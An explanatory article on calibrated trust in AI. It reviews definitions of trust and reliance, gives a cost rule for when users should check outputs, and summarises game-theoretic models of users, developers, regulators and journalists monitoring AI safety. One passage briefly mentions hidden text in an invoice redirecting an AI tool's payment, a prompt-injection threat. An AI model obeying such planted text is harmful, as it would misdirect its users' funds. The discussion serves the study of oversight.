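# Trust in AI as a continuing process: reliance, checking, and scrutiny by journalists and auditors

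## What calibrated trust means

Trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is people's willingness to depend on an AI system, or on the company that makes it, without checking each time. Psychologists and engineers have long studied this willingness in pilots, ships' crews and factory operators, who had to decide when to leave an automatic controller alone. AI products add a difficulty because their makers can change them after people have learned how far to trust them.

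In an imaginary case, a small manufacturer buys an AI tool in January that reads suppliers' invoices and proposes payments. For the first weeks, the firm's bookkeeper compares every proposed payment with the purchase order and the delivery note, and finds few mistakes. By April she compares only the large payments, and by June she mostly clicks "approve". Meanwhile, the tool's developer has replaced the underlying model twice, though the screen looks the same. Nobody at the firm knows whether the tool now makes fewer, more, or different mistakes than it did in January.

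Reliance is acting on what an AI system produces, regardless of how the user feels about it. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (Benk et al., 2023) gives the example of a physician who accepts a medical AI's predictions. Trustworthiness is how safe and dependable the system and its developer actually are. A user who trusts them more than that warrants is overtrusting, and one who trusts them less is undertrusting. Trust is calibrated when it matches their trustworthiness and changes with it.

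Monitoring, or checking, means spending time, effort or money to find out whether the system or its developer behaved well. The monitoring cost is the amount of these that one check takes. A vigilant user keeps up some monitoring even after a good record, while a complacent user monitors less than the risk warrants because the system has seldom failed. The bookkeeper in June could be complacent or sensible, depending on numbers she does not have.

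### Matching trust to a system

Calibrated trust is the ideal of trust that corresponds exactly to what a system can do. Kraus (2019), in *The more you know*, a study of highly automated driving, credits the idea to Muir (1987). Lee and See developed it into a general account in *Trust in automation* (2004), which begins with accidents. Pilots who trusted their autopilot failed to take over as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, by contrast, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Overtrust leads people to rely on automation when they should not ("misuse"), and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, leads them to refuse it when they should rely on it ("disuse").

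Lee and See say that for trust to match capability, it needs good resolution as well as the right overall level. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When it is poor, a large change in the system produces only a small change in trust. The bookkeeper probably has this problem. If the tool's wrong payments rise tenfold, from 2 in a thousand to 20, 98% of payments are still correct and the tool feels as good as ever.

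Trust also varies in how specific it is. A user with high functional specificity trusts an AI tool for some tasks and not others, such as typed invoices from regular suppliers but not handwritten credit notes. A user with high temporal specificity adjusts her trust as the tool's capability changes, while a user with low temporal specificity responds only to long-run shifts. Every update tests whether users adjust their trust in this way, which is harder if they do not know that an update has happened.

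If the bookkeeper knows that the tool is right 98% of the time and trusts it to exactly that degree, she still has no help in deciding which invoice to open. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) illustrates this with a classifier that is right half the time, no better than a coin flip. If an explanation shows the user which kinds of case it gets right, she can reasonably trust it on those cases, although its accuracy has not changed. The paper concludes that trusting a model's correctness means knowing the patterns that separate its correct outputs from its incorrect ones. More generally, it argues that people trust an AI system to keep a particular "contract", an explicit or implicit undertaking such as reading amounts correctly or not discriminating by race. Such trust requires that the user see some risk, and a system can be trustworthy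 for one contract and not for another.

The main contribution of Jacovi, Miller and their colleagues is a causal test of whether trust is warranted. Trust is warranted when a change in the system's trustworthiness would change the trust. A user might trust a model's predictions because its interface looks polished. Good interfaces and good models tend to go together, since both cost money, but the interface does not make the predictions accurate. If the predictions got worse and the interface stayed the same, her trust would not change, so it is unwarranted even if the model happens to be excellent. They propose testing this by measuring trust, handicapping or improving the model, and then measuring trust again. Developers change the model for every customer at once when they ship an update, but usually nobody measures trust before and after.

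Jacovi and Miller note that others call warranted trust "calibrated", but trust can be one without being the other. If a user's trust rises only slightly when a model's accuracy goes from 50% to 99%, it passes the causal test for warranted trust but is badly calibrated. Another user may have the right level of trust only because she likes the font, so her trust is calibrated but not warranted. Philosophers use "warranted" more loosely. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it can describe trust that is justified, well-grounded or simply plausible. For a person deciding what to do with an output, the useful notion is warranted reliance, which means reliance justified by the available evidence about this system for this task.

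### Attitude, moral relation or reduced checking

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that an agent will help someone reach their goals when that person is uncertain and vulnerable. They distinguish trust from reliance, which is a behaviour. Following the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, they say that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a controller and still work by hand because he has no time to engage it, so a count of how often people use a machine does not measure their trust in it. Willingness to depend is an intention, the next step after attitude. It is closer to the 1995 definition by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, whether or not one can monitor that party. Lee and See describe this definition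 as the most widely used.

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier argues that trusting people means depending on their good will, and so accepting that they could do harm while not expecting them to. Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, only relied on those habits. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. On this account, the bookkeeper can trust the developer but can only rely on the tool. The developer is rather like the shopkeeper in another of Baier's examples. Customers may rely on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits to keep poison off the shelves, and may also trust him to want them unharmed, at least while that wish does not conflict with his profits.

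Onora O'Neill also treats trust as something people place in other people and in institutions, but she puts less weight on good will. A patient may trust a doctor for her professionalism without expecting good will. In her lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* O'Neill argues that trust is valuable to those who place it only if they place it well, which takes evidence of honesty, competence and reliability. Attitudes are easy to poll, she says, because they can "float free of evidence". A person can report low trust in bank managers yet sensibly trust the one she knows. On O'Neill's view, then, we can't tell whether a rise in surveyed trust in AI is good or bad without establishing whether the AI deserves it.

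Other writers define trust by what the trusting person stops doing. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann described trust as a way of reducing complexity, because the person who trusts can ignore many possibilities. The philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo, whom The Next Web (2020) quoted on ethical guidelines for AI, defines trust as delegating a task and no longer supervising how the other party does it. She concludes that people should want reliable AI systems that they keep monitoring, rather than trust in AI, because an attacker can manipulate a system without the user knowing.

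Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, describes much the same suspension of checking but views it more favorably. A walker who trusts the ground does not think about it. In a muddy field full of gopher holes, he still has to rely on the ground, but he examines it before each step, so he relies on it without trusting it. People have limited minds and cannot question everything, so Nguyen thinks they must often leave things unquestioned to function. Not questioning also makes them vulnerable to errors. Someone who acts on her phone's calendar without a second look will go to the wrong place if the entry is wrong. Nguyen offers this as another form of trust, not as a replacement for accounts like Baier's. It comes in degrees, because a disposition not to question can be stronger or weaker.

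These accounts disagree about whether the bookkeeper trusts the tool in February, when she thinks highly of it but still compares every payment. Lee and See can say that she does, while Taddeo has to say that she does not. Baier would say that we can only sensibly ask whether she trusts the developer. Part of this is a dispute over a word, but the choice of definition matters to anyone who wants to raise or lower trust. A campaign for "more trust in AI" could be asking people to feel more warmly toward AI or to check it less. Defining trust as reduced checking has the advantage that an observer can see how much someone checks, and the formal models of trust as reduced monitoring build on this definition.

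Nguyen also answers people who say that trust in an object is really trust in its designers. A climber inspecting an old rope wants to know whether it will still hold after all its use, which has little to do with the manufacturer's intentions. This answer works for ropes but less well for an AI tool that the developer can replace overnight, since trusting the tool includes trusting the developer's latest changes. In *Hinge trust*, Coliva (2025) goes further than Nguyen and places the most basic trust before justified belief, as a stance towards one's senses and surroundings that makes inquiry possible. If so, nobody can calibrate all of their trust. But trust in an invoice tool is not that basic, since the bookkeeper began by examining the tool's record and could do so again.

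### An objection to calibration as a goal

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers have applied calibration far beyond the problems it suits. Benk also worked on the review of trust research cited above, so this criticism comes from inside the field. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail in fog, with a thunderstorm coming. An AI tool correctly identifies the left path as the shorter one and recommends it. The path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The tool was trustworthy and the hiker trusted it, but knowing this is little help in judging whether the decision was a good one.

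The example draws on a distinction from decision theory. In a "small world", a person can list the possible states and consequences, and the probabilities are known or knowable. In a "large world" she can't, and she may not even have decided what she wants. Benk and Sokol say that calibration assumes a small world in several ways. It needs an oracle, a source of truth about whether an output was correct. It needs a stable benchmark, but an AI system may change the user's goals and therefore the standard for judging the system. It also needs a fixed frame, in which the only decision is whether to accept the recommendation. The hiker could have waited, turned back or asked someone more experienced. Delegating to the tool was one of several strategies, and a study that records only whether he followed the advice leaves out the others.

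This objection has little force for the bookkeeper's daily work, because she can check a proposed payment against the purchase order, which serves as the oracle, though checking takes time. It has more force if she asks the same tool whether the firm should drop its oldest supplier. There may be no correct answer to compare with, and the tool's reply may change what she thinks the firm is for. She can infer almost nothing about this reply from her good record with the tool on invoices. Calibration does not apply to the recommendation as a whole, but it still applies to parts of the reply, such as whether the supplier delivered late four times last year. Jacovi and Miller's contracts are one way to specify those parts.

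The hiker's case is weaker than it looks. His tool worked as promised, which meant only finding the shorter path, and he asked it the wrong question. The case shows that calibrated trust is not enough for a good decision, which few people would deny, but it is still useful for the part of the decision it covers. The argument is also conceptual, and Benk and Sokol report no experiment in which people decide better once researchers stop aiming at calibration. They concede that people find it hard to call a decision successful when it ends in a head injury, however sound the process was. Their title also overstates their position, since they accept in the text that calibration is valuable for well-specified problems and do not call trust irrelevant. Their argument does still show that calibration is limited in scope. The objection about shifting goals is the most serious part, because measuring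 the system's accuracy better would not answer it.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

If a correct answer exists, researchers can measure whether people rely on a system when they should. They can measure the share of correct outputs that a user accepts and the share of wrong outputs that she catches. These two rates are better than a count of how often she goes along with the system, which is a poor measure on its own. Benk and Sokol note that studies have tied this count to both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance.

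Say the invoice tool proposes 1,000 payments, of which 980 are right and 20 are wrong, and give them to three invented users.

| User | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs caught | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 980 of 980 (100%) | 0 of 20 (0%) | 100% |
| Rejects 65 at random | about 916 of 980 (93.5%) | about 1 of 20 (6.5%) | 93.5% |
| Rejects 65 after looking for trouble | 931 of 980 (95%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 93.5% |

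Two users can agree with a tool equally often even though one is guessing and the other is checking the outputs. A user who overtrusts the tool catches a low share of its wrong outputs, and a user who undertrusts it accepts a low share of its correct ones. Someone who becomes more suspicious of everything will catch more wrong outputs but accept fewer correct ones, so a warning can raise the catch rate without helping users tell good outputs from bad.

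The catch rate is hard to measure for a good system because there are so few errors to catch. With 2 wrong payments in a thousand, the rate can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent, and which one it is depends mostly on luck. An experimenter can plant extra errors to get a usable number, but the system being studied then fails more often than the real one. Both rates also leave out the time spent checking. Rechecking every invoice would raise the catch rate, but it might be a poor use of the year.

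### When a check pays for itself

A simple rule brings cost in. Let *p* be the chance that an output is wrong, *L* the loss if a wrong output goes through, *c* the chance that a check catches the error, and *k* the cost of the check. Checking pays when

*p* × *L* × *c* > *k*

Suppose a wrong payment costs the bookkeeper's firm $5,000, a check catches 90% of errors, and each check takes $20 of her time. If the tool is wrong 2% of the time, a check saves 0.02 × $5,000 × 0.9 = $90 on average, well above the $20 it costs, so she should check. If the tool is wrong 0.2% of the time, a check saves only $9, so she should not. Checking breaks even at an error rate of about 0.44%, or one wrong payment in 225.

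So a user who catches no errors can still be relying on the tool appropriately, if errors are rare and checks are expensive enough. Clicking "approve" in June may have been right. By the same rule, nobody should trust the tool equally on every task. At the same 0.2% error rate, a $20 check is easily justified for a payment that would cost $50,000 if wrong, because the check again saves $90 on average.

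The rule doesn't include a way to estimate *p*. The bookkeeper learned the error rate by checking. Suppose it was 0.2% when she stopped, and an update then raises it to 2%. Under the rule she should now check, but she is still using the old rate, and because she has stopped checking, she has no new observations to correct it with. She passes up an average net saving of $70 per invoice while believing she is being efficient. Some errors will come to light in other ways, such as when a supplier complains about a short payment, but suppliers complain less about overpayments.

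A check therefore also provides information about the next thousand invoices, which the rule doesn't count. Occasional checks provide some of this information, but slowly. At a 2% error rate and a 90% catch rate, she needs about 56 checks on average to find one error. If she checks one invoice in twenty, that takes more than 1,100 invoices. Even 100 clean checks in a row are only moderate evidence that the error rate is low. The probability of that result is about 84% if the error rate is 0.2%, and about 16% if it is 2%.

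She would do better to concentrate her checks just after each update. A hundred checks cost $2,000, which is less than the savings she forgoes by leaving thirty invoices unchecked when the error rate is 2%. This plan depends on the developer announcing its updates. It also assumes she will keep catching 90% of errors when nearly every invoice she checks is correct, which is doubtful because people grow complacent.

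### Faults a user cannot see

All of this concerns faults that someone can find by comparing an output with the right document, such as a wrong amount or an invented order number. Other faults leave each output looking fine. The tool might hold up payments to small suppliers more often than to large ones, a pattern that nobody can see in one invoice and that may not stand out even across one firm's invoices. It might keep confidential price lists that the developer promised to delete. Hidden text in an invoice might be able to redirect a payment, though no one has yet tried it on this firm. The developer might have skipped a safety test to ship the last update on time.

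For such faults *c* is close to zero, so the left side of the rule is also close to zero, however large the loss. A user who does not check for them is acting rationally. But the faults remain, and finding them takes someone who, unlike the user, has access to many customers' results, the model itself, the developer's internal records, or employees willing to talk.

Jacovi and Miller list ways people can come to trust a system through its behaviour. Expert opinion can replace the user's own inspection, and test sets can check one contract, or expected behaviour, at a time. For example, to support the claim that a model does not discriminate by race, an evaluator can compare its performance on two large, convincingly chosen groups of people. Such evidence holds only while the test cases resemble the cases users bring and the system stays the same. An update can invalidate both a careful evaluation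 and a user's past experience with the system.

A user who turns to an outside expert must also judge whether that expert deserves trust, which Jacovi and Miller point out is a question about trust between people, not trust in AI. O'Neill explains that this is difficult because untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness, since a false claim that anyone can detect achieves nothing. She argues that those who hold institutions to account should give non-experts evidence they can use. A technical report that the bookkeeper cannot read may still lead the developer to behave better, but it doesn't help her decide how far to trust the tool.

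## Game theory of users who check less over time

The rule for when a check is worthwhile takes the tool's error rate as given. But that rate depends partly on how much the developer spends on safety, and this spending can depend on whether customers would notice the difference. If the bookkeeper and users like her all click "approve" without checking, the developer can skip a safety test and lose no sales. A user who stops checking therefore loses information and slightly weakens the developer's incentive to keep the tool good. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, can model both effects.

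In evolutionary game theory, nobody has to calculate a best move. Each member of a population follows a fixed rule of behaviour, or strategy, and collects payoffs from meeting others. From time to time members compare payoffs and tend to copy whoever is doing better, so strategies that pay well spread. Biologists developed the theory, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) explains, "evolution" can also mean cultural change in beliefs and norms. In a small population, a poor strategy can spread by luck. In a very large one luck averages out, and each strategy's share follows the replicator equation:

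growth rate of a strategy's share = its payoff − the population's average payoff

*Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (Fontanari, 2024) gives an elementary proof that random copying between individuals leads to the replicator equation in the limit. A state is stable if the population returns to it after a few members try something else.

### A strategy that eases off after a good record

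*When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) uses game theory to study trust as reduced checking. Its players meet repeatedly in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each can cooperate or defect. Each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both defect than if both cooperate. In tit-for-tat, a well-known strategy for the repeated game, a player cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Game theorists usually assume that seeing this move doesn't reduce the player's payoff. In this paper's model it does, because checking takes time in practice, as when a customer tries to find out whether a shop's chatbot recommended the best product or the most profitable one.

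Their new strategy begins as tit-for-tat. Once the partner has a good enough record, the player cooperates by default and checks only occasionally. If a check reveals a defection, she goes back to tit-for-tat. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, tested the strategy in a wider range of games. In their main runs, a player starts to trust after three cooperative moves and then has a 25% chance of checking each round. A relationship lasts 50 rounds on average.

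The trusting strategy spreads because it requires fewer checks. Over 50 rounds with a cooperative partner, a tit-for-tat player checks 50 times and a trusting player about 15. If cooperation earns each player 1 point a round and each check subtracts 0.25, two tit-for-tat players average 0.75 points a round each, and two trusting players about 0.93.

Perret and colleagues also included a strategy designed to abuse this trust by cooperating until the partner checks less often, then defecting. Against a player who checks one round in four, the exploiter gets away with about four defections, then earns nothing for the remaining forty or so rounds. Even with the model's largest reward for defecting, 2 points, it averages only about 0.2 points a round against a trusting player. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the trusting strategy is the most common of the five when monitoring costs are intermediate.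 When those costs are very high, players who always defect become the most common.

Players in the model can also slip, defecting by accident when they mean to cooperate. Between two tit-for-tat players, one slip sets off repeated retaliation. A player who checks only one round in four misses three slips in four, so she doesn't retaliate against those. Perret and colleagues find that in the Prisoner's Dilemma trust adds the most cooperation when players slip in about 2% to 3% of rounds. A trusting player who does catch a slip returns to tit-for-tat for the rest of the game, because lost trust can't be regained in this model.

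Trust matters less in a Stag Hunt, a game in which cooperating is the best reply to a partner who cooperates. The trusting strategy still spreads, but it adds little cooperation unless players make mistakes. Once nearly everyone cooperates, players who never check gain just as much from cooperation without the effort of monitoring.

Perret, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Formalising Trust as Reduced Monitoring in Human-AI Interaction*, apply the same measure of trust to people and AI systems. But in all these games both players face the same choices, unlike a customer and an AI company.

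### Users and developers as separate populations

Bashir and colleagues (2026) gave users and developers different roles in *Trust or Check?*, a paper first titled *Trust as Monitoring*. Players copy others in the same role. A developer supplies either safe AI in every round or unsafe AI in every round. A user has five strategies, which differ in whether she adopts the product and how often she checks it.

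The paper's main example runs for ten rounds. A user gains 4 from each round with a safe product and loses 0.8 from each round with an unsafe one. The unsafe payoff is the safe payoff multiplied by a risk factor, *μ*, which is −0.2 here. A positive *μ* would mean that users still benefit from unsafe AI. Each check reduces the user's payoff by *ε*. Users who ease off check in each of the first three rounds and then with a probability of 25% in each later round, so they make 4.75 checks on average instead of ten.

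| User strategy | What the user does | Average payoff per round, safe developer | Average payoff per round, unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind adopter | Always uses the product, never checks | 4 | −0.8 |
| Non-adopter | Never uses it | 0 | 0 |
| Constant checker | Checks every round, stops using the product if it is unsafe | 4 − *ε* | −0.08 − *ε* |
| Trust-based checker | The same, but checks less after good conduct | 4 − 0.475*ε* | −0.08 − *ε* |
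| Distrust-based checker | The same, but checks less after bad conduct | 4 − *ε* | −0.08 − 0.475*ε* |

All three kinds of checker try an unsafe product once, lose 0.8, and stay away for the other nine rounds, so they average −0.08 per round. They keep checking after they quit, presumably to see whether the developer has improved.

A developer gains 4 from each round in which someone uses its product. Making the product safe costs the developer *c* = 0.5 a round, whether or not anyone adopts it. (In the earlier rule for checking, *c* stood for the chance of catching an error.) An unsafe developer avoids this cost but pays a penalty *v* for each round of use. With *v* = 0.1, a safe developer earns 3.5 a round from any user who adopts. An unsafe one earns 3.9 from a blind adopter and 0.39 from a checker.

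Bashir and colleagues chose these values to show how the model behaves, and nobody has measured them in a real market. The percentages from here to the account of the simulations are calculated from the payoffs, and the paper does not report them.

### When it pays to stop checking

A user's best strategy depends on the monitoring cost and the share of developers who are safe. A trust-based checker avoids most of the loss from an unsafe developer but also incurs monitoring costs with safe ones. At a monitoring cost of 0.1, blind adoption does better only when more than about 93% of developers are safe; at a cost of 0.5, the threshold falls to 48%. Above a cost of 0.72, blind adoption always does better, because even with an unsafe developer, ten checks cost more than the harm they prevent.

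The comparison changes a little when users can choose from all five strategies. The table shows the share of safe developers at which each strategy has the highest payoff. Constant checkers are not in the table because they always do worse than one of the types of user who check less over time.

| Monitoring cost | Non-adopter | Distrust-based checker | Trust-based checker | Blind adopter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
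| 0.1 | below 3% | 3% to 50% | 50% to 93% | above 93% |
| 0.5 | below 8% | 8% to 49% | never | above 49% |
| 1 | below 16% | 16% to 20% | never | above 20% |

The strategy that looks most like ordinary trust, checking closely at first and less after a good record, is best only when most developers are safe and a check lowers the user's payoff only slightly. Once a check lowers it by more than about 0.49, roughly an eighth of the payoff from a round with a safe product, a user always does better with some other strategy.

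### Free-riding on vigilant users

Suppose every user adopts, some blindly and the rest with one of the checking strategies. A safe developer earns 3.5 per user regardless of the mix. An unsafe developer earns 3.9 from each blind adopter and 0.39 from each checker, so its average falls below 3.5 once checkers make up about 11% of users. Safety is then more profitable, and blind adopters get safe products too.

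The minority of users who still check have no individual reason to continue. If 20% of users are checking and one of them stops, developers do not notice, and she saves the effort of checking. Every other checker can reason the same way, or copy a neighbour who has stopped and is doing slightly better. The share of users who check then falls below 11%, and unsafe developers start to earn more than safe ones. Each user was right to stop given what the others were doing, but together they removed developers' incentive to stay safe.

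The share of users who must check for developers to prefer safety depends on the penalty, *v*, and the cost of safety, *c*. With no penalty it rises to 14%, and with a penalty of 0.4 it falls to 3%. If *v* reaches *c*, developers prefer safety even when nobody checks. If safety costs 2 instead of 0.5, more than half of users must check. The monitoring cost does not affect this share, but it determines how bad the market must get before checking becomes worthwhile again.

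### Cycles of trust and neglect

When the penalty is below the cost of safety, these two thresholds produce a cycle. With a monitoring cost of 0.5 and developers who start out safe, users shift from checking to blind adoption. Once fewer than 11% of users check, unsafe developers become more common. When fewer than about 49% of developers are safe, checking becomes the better strategy for users again, and more of them check. Once more than 11% do, safety becomes the better strategy for developers again, and the cycle repeats.

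Bashir and colleagues see this pattern when they solve the replicator equations numerically with *c* = 0.5, *v* = 0.1 and equal starting shares for all strategies. At a monitoring cost of 0.5, blind adopters are often the largest group, but distrust-based checkers periodically displace them. The share of safe developers swings from nearly all to nearly none and back.

The paper connects the cycles with a mixture of blind adopters and non-adopters. By its own condition, that mixture can exist only when *v* is at least as large as *c*, and in this run *v* is smaller. The payoffs suggest that the cycles centre on a mixture of blind adopters and checkers instead, in which about 11% of users check and 49% of developers are safe. The paper leaves such mixtures off its list of possible equilibria, but the payoffs allow them when unsafe AI harms users and the cost of checking is low enough.

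This centre lies at about 93% safe developers when the monitoring cost is 0.1, and at about 20% when it is 1. A lower monitoring cost therefore greatly improves safety, even though the required share of checkers stays at 11%, because users resume checking after a smaller decline. At a cost of 1, a swing can also take the share of safe developers below one in six, where users do better by staying away than by adopting blindly. In the paper's run at that cost, users at first adopt blindly, developers exploit them, and the market ends with unsafe products that nobody uses.

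Bashir and colleagues report that, at the lowest monitoring cost, developers quickly become safe and distrust-based checkers come to dominate. With *v* below *c*, this outcome cannot be permanent. As long as checking has any cost, blind adopters in a market of safe developers get slightly higher payoffs than checkers and slowly replace them. This safe period may still last a long time, because the blind adopters' advantage is small and hardly any unsafe developers remain for others to copy.

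### Three stable states

The replicator analysis gives three simple states that can last:

| State | Condition for stability |
|---|---|
| Unsafe AI that nobody adopts | Unsafe AI harms users (*μ* below 0) |
| Unsafe AI that everybody adopts | Unsafe AI still benefits users (*μ* above 0), and *v* is below *c* |
| Safe AI that everybody adopts | *v* is above *c* |

When unsafe AI harms its users, a market they have abandoned stays abandoned. No user gains by adopting first, because every product is unsafe, and no developer gains by paying for safety, because it has no customers. This is true however large the penalty for unsafe products is, because a developer with no users pays no penalty.

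Unsafe AI can be popular only if users still benefit from it, perhaps because the harm falls on someone else. Checking then has no value to the user, because she would spend effort looking for a fault and, if she found one, give up a product she was better off keeping. Only the penalty can make developers act safely in such a market. In the paper's simulations with a positive *μ*, most users adopt the product, and safety depends on a strong penalty.

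The third state, in which AI is safe and widely adopted, is the desirable one. Bashir and colleagues say in their abstract that it arises when penalties exceed the extra cost of safety and users can still afford occasional checks. Their stability result contains only the first condition. In this stable state, every user is a blind adopter. If a few checkers appear, they bear the cost of checks that never find anything, and they die out faster the more a check costs. The penalty alone keeps developers building safe AI. This undercuts the paper's conclusion that regulation by itself is not enough, at least for keeping a market safe once it is safe.

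Checkers can help an abandoned market become safe more easily than blind adopters can. Suppose the penalty is 1, double the cost of safety. If only blind adopters return, they must make up half of all users before safe developers earn more than unsafe ones. If checkers return instead, about 14% is enough, because they quickly leave unsafe developers and stay with safe ones. Checkers also have reason to return earlier. With a monitoring cost of 0.1, a distrust-based checker gains by adopting when only 3% of developers are safe, while a blind adopter needs 17%. Once the market has recovered, it stays safe even if the checkers disappear.

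Monitoring therefore matters most when users have abandoned the market and need a way back, or when the penalty is too weak to keep developers acting safely without users' checks. In the second case, checks lead to cycles in which the number of developers acting safely rises and falls, rather than to a stable safe market.

The penalty *v* also assumes monitoring by someone other than the users. In the model, an unsafe developer pays *v* for every round of use, even when all its users are blind adopters, so *v* is best read as an average, the size of a fine multiplied by the chance that an authority discovers the offence. Users' checks have no effect on *v*. If the authority relied on complaints from customers who check, *v* would shrink as those customers disappeared and would no longer sustain the safe state.

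### Luck and learning

Bashir and colleagues also simulated finite populations of 100 users and 100 developers, where chance affects the outcome. Earning more makes a strategy only slightly more likely to be copied. If a neighbour earns 1 point more than a user, the user copies that neighbour with a probability of about 52.5%. New strategies appear so rarely that each one either takes over or vanishes before the next arrives.

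With a weak penalty and without the two strategies that check less over time, most users stay away and most developers are unsafe. As the penalty rises above the cost of safety, blind adopters and safe developers become dominant. When Bashir and colleagues add the two strategies, one based on trust and the other on distrust, these become dominant as long as a check costs less than about 0.2. They lose their advantage at costs of 0.5 and 1, where users mostly adopt blindly or not at all. Adding the two strategies raises adoption at every checking cost tested.

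Because copying in the model is only loosely tied to payoffs, some of the reported increase in adoption may come from the larger set having a greater share of strategies that involve adopting the product. The smaller set contains three strategies, two of which involve adoption, while the larger set contains five, four of which do. If users ignored payoffs and drifted at random, adoption would still rise from 67% to 80%.

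The rarity of new strategies also means that all users nearly always do the same thing. A lasting mixture of 11% checkers and 89% free-riders cannot form, so checking disappears unless it is worthwhile for everyone. Bashir and colleagues tested a more varied population with Q-learning, in which each simulated user or developer keeps a running estimate of every strategy's payoff, usually picks the strategy with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries one at random.

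In the base case, the learners experiment 1% of the time. At a monitoring cost of 0, the three checking strategies are about equally common and developers are safe. At a cost of 1, many users become blind adopters, but enough trust-based checkers remain to keep developers from becoming unsafe. At 1.5, more developers become unsafe. At 2, the checkers disappear, then developers become unsafe and users leave.

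Safety thus persists at higher monitoring costs here than under copying, although the payoffs are the same. At a monitoring cost of 1, a blind adopter earns more than a trust-based checker with either kind of developer, so the remaining checkers are making a mistake. They probably persist because learners who seldom experiment can be slow to discover that another strategy has a higher payoff.

Experimenting also helps by keeping some users checking at random. When Bashir and colleagues raise the rate of experimentation to 10%, 56% of developers stay safe even at a cost of 2. Three of the five strategies involve checking, so random choice alone keeps about 6% of users checking at any moment, over half of the 11% that developers respond to. When learners adapt faster and experiment only 0.1% of the time, safety collapses at a cost of 1. In this model, random checks protect other users even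 when they don't benefit the person checking, but users who quickly learn what is best for themselves stop providing that protection.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The most important simplification is that a developer never changes its conduct during a game. A user could therefore learn all she needs from one accurate check in the first round. Checking once and then stopping is not among the five strategies, but it would beat all three that involve checking. Blind adoption would beat it only when the share of safe developers reached about 99% at a monitoring cost of 0.1, 93% at 0.5 and 86% at 1. The thresholds for the trust-based checker are much lower, partly because she keeps incurring the monitoring cost after she has learned how the developer behaves.

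Real users have a reason to check again because developers release updates. The model has no developer like the exploiter in the work of Perret and colleagues, who behaves well until the partner relaxes. With a penalty of 0.1, a developer that supplied safe AI for three rounds and unsafe AI after that would earn 3.78 a round from blind adopters and about 2.4 from trust-based checkers. About 20% of users, instead of 11%, would have to be trust-based checkers for a developer to earn more by always supplying safe AI. The 11% figure would also be less secure because the exploiter's early record would look exactly like a safe developer's.

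Checks are also assumed to be always accurate. Han and colleagues state this assumption for their trusting strategy, in which a player who pays enough for a check always learns what the partner did. If instead each check had a 25% chance of revealing unsafe conduct, constant checkers would use an unsafe product for nearly four rounds on average before leaving, and about 16% of users would have to be constant checkers to make safe conduct more profitable than unsafe conduct. At a 5% chance, about 52% would have to be constant checkers. For faults that no user can see, such as a skipped safety test, no number of checkers would be enough.

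The assumption that users who have quit still bear the cost of checking has the opposite effect, making checking look less worthwhile than it is. Someone who stops using an invoice tool does not normally keep inspecting its output. At a checking cost of 0.5, blind adoption overtakes trust-based checking when 48% of developers are safe, but this threshold would rise to 74% if the cost ended when users quit. At a cost of 1, trust-based checking never does better than blind adoption under the original payoffs, but with this change it would do better until 57% of developers were safe.

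All users in the model have the same benefits and the same monitoring cost, which Bashir and colleagues list as a limitation. In practice, a bank with its own testing team may check an AI tool far more cheaply than a small manufacturer can. If such customers brought in more than 11% of a developer's income and checked for their own reasons, small firms could rely on those checks without causing these customers to check less. Small firms would be protected only from the faults that banks look for, and only if the developer sold everyone the same product.

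The model also assumes that users do not talk to each other. Each user learns about a developer only from her own checks, and she can put pressure on the developer only by no longer using its product. If a bookkeeper discovers that the tool invents order numbers, she stops using it, but the firm next door does not hear about the problem and keeps relying on the tool when it approves payments.

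## Game theory of journalists as a source of information

The firm next door could learn from a news story what the bookkeeper discovered. If someone inside the AI company talks to a journalist, a story could also reveal faults that customers can't see, such as a skipped safety test. Bashir and colleagues list media investigation and public scrutiny among the ways to monitor AI, but their model doesn't include journalists. Some of the same researchers have added journalists in other papers to study whether news coverage can work as soft regulation, which puts pressure on a company through its reputation and lost business rather than the law. These papers share authors and methods, so their agreement is only weak evidence for their findings. The costs and benefits in their models are again illustrative values, not measurements from a real market.

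### Regulators with a public reputation

The work on journalists grew out of a model of regulators. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) studies a game between users, developers and regulators. Users choose whether to adopt AI, and "trust" in this paper means adoption rather than reduced checking. Developers make safe or unsafe products. Regulators either pay for effective enforcement or save the money, and they receive funding only when users adopt.

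In the basic version, a regulator gets the same funding whether or not it enforces the rules. Enforcement costs money, so a regulator always does better by doing nothing. Raising the fine for unsafe products doesn't help, because no regulator has a reason to impose it.

Alalawi and colleagues tried two remedies. One rewards regulators for each unsafe developer they catch. In their example, enforcement costs 0.5 and the reward exceeds the cost of punishing by 1.5, so even if every user adopts, regulators gain from enforcing only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. Once most developers are safe, regulators have too few offenders to catch, so they stop enforcing and unsafe products return. From some starting points, the model repeats this cycle forever.

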